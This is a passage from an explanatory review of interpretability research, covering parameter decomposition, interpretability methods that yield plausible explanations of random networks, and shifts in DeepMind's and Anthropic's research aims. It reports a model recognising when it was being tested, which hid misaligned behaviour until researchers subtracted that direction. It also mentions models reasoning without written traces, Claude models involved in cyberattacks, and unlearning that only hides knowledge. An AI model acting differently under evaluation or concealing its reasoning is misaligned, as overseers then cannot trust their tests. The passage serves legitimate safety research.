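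### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Neurons and autoencoder features both describe activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights themselves into pieces that each do one thing. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a version from May 2026 that writes every weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece takes the dot product of its input with $v_i$ and outputs $u_i$ multiplied by the result. For example, if $v$ is (3, 1) and $u$ is (1, 2), the input (1, 1) gives a dot product of 4, so the piece outputs (4, 8). The input (1, −3) gives a dot product of 0, so the piece outputs (0, 0) and removing it makes no difference on that input.

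Any matrix has many decompositions like this, and most of them are meaningless. To find a useful one, Goodfire looks for pieces that are needed as rarely as possible. A helper network predicts the smallest set of pieces needed for each prompt. The training program then tests this prediction by searching for combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces that change the output when removed or kept. If a piece that stores the capital of France is irrelevant to a prompt about the colour of the sky, changing it in any way should not affect the answer.

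Goodfire applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights and split its 24 matrices into about 10,000 pieces. Many of these pieces were active in recognisable contexts. One detected the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". The researchers changed its output to the vector for "o", and the model then completed every emoticon as a shocked face. The edit had few side effects, though ordinary further training had slightly fewer.

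The method also works on attention, which most other methods explain only in part. It found pairs of query and key pieces, spread across several heads, that together attend to the previous token. In "the princess lost her crown", it traced the prediction of "her" along two routes. One carried the information that a princess is female, and the other used the verb "lost" to favour pronouns such as "her".

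Linsefors cites this decomposition as evidence against superposition among neurons, because it has fewer active pieces in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons. But the decomposed model has less than a hundredth as many weights as Llama 3 8B, and Goodfire expects the method to need further changes before it works on larger models.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

In a search through a language model's neurons, some can match a pattern by chance. If each of Llama 3 8B's neurons has a one in a thousand chance of matching a pattern by accident, about 459 of them will match it. The same problem appeared in 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis found apparent brain activity because it tested thousands of points without correcting for the number of tests.

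*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the field has a more serious form of this problem. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, methods for finding circuits and several other techniques gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing to explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that in many settings, sparse autoencoders fitted to random transformers scored about as well as those fitted to trained ones, both for how accurately they rebuilt activations and for how well automated descriptions matched their features.

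A network with random weights still produces different activations for different texts, so a feature can respond to a particular word, and a probe for angry reviews can learn which activations go with words like "awful". The description of such a feature may be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned to do.

Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on a random network, as the Othello researchers did with their probes. Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions in the same model. Changing the output by intervening on the network is stronger evidence, since swapping Texas for California in a random network can't make it output "Sacramento". But interventions aren't a complete safeguard. The dead-salmon paper also criticises causal abstraction, which uses interventions to match a network's activations to the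 steps of a proposed algorithm.

### Why two teams changed their aims

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. It also named obstacles that better features wouldn't remove. For example, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it unclear what the first part did.

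The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a direction for this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the model, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

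DeepMind's team now recommends choosing a practical problem, trying the simplest methods first and judging the results by a measurable task, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The team didn't rule out that full reverse-engineering would eventually work, and called it one bet among several. The neuron studies from 2026 weaken one of the team's reasons for this advice, because neurons are part of the network and so studying them avoids an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The studies don't solve the problem of compensation or explain behaviour that develops over many rounds of tool use.

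Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than disappointment. Recent Claude models have been involved in serious incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. A model's written reasoning may also become less useful for this, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

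By this practical standard, neurons have had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without any extra training. This generally worked better than searching for keywords but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for removing dangerous knowledge from a model appeared to hide it instead.
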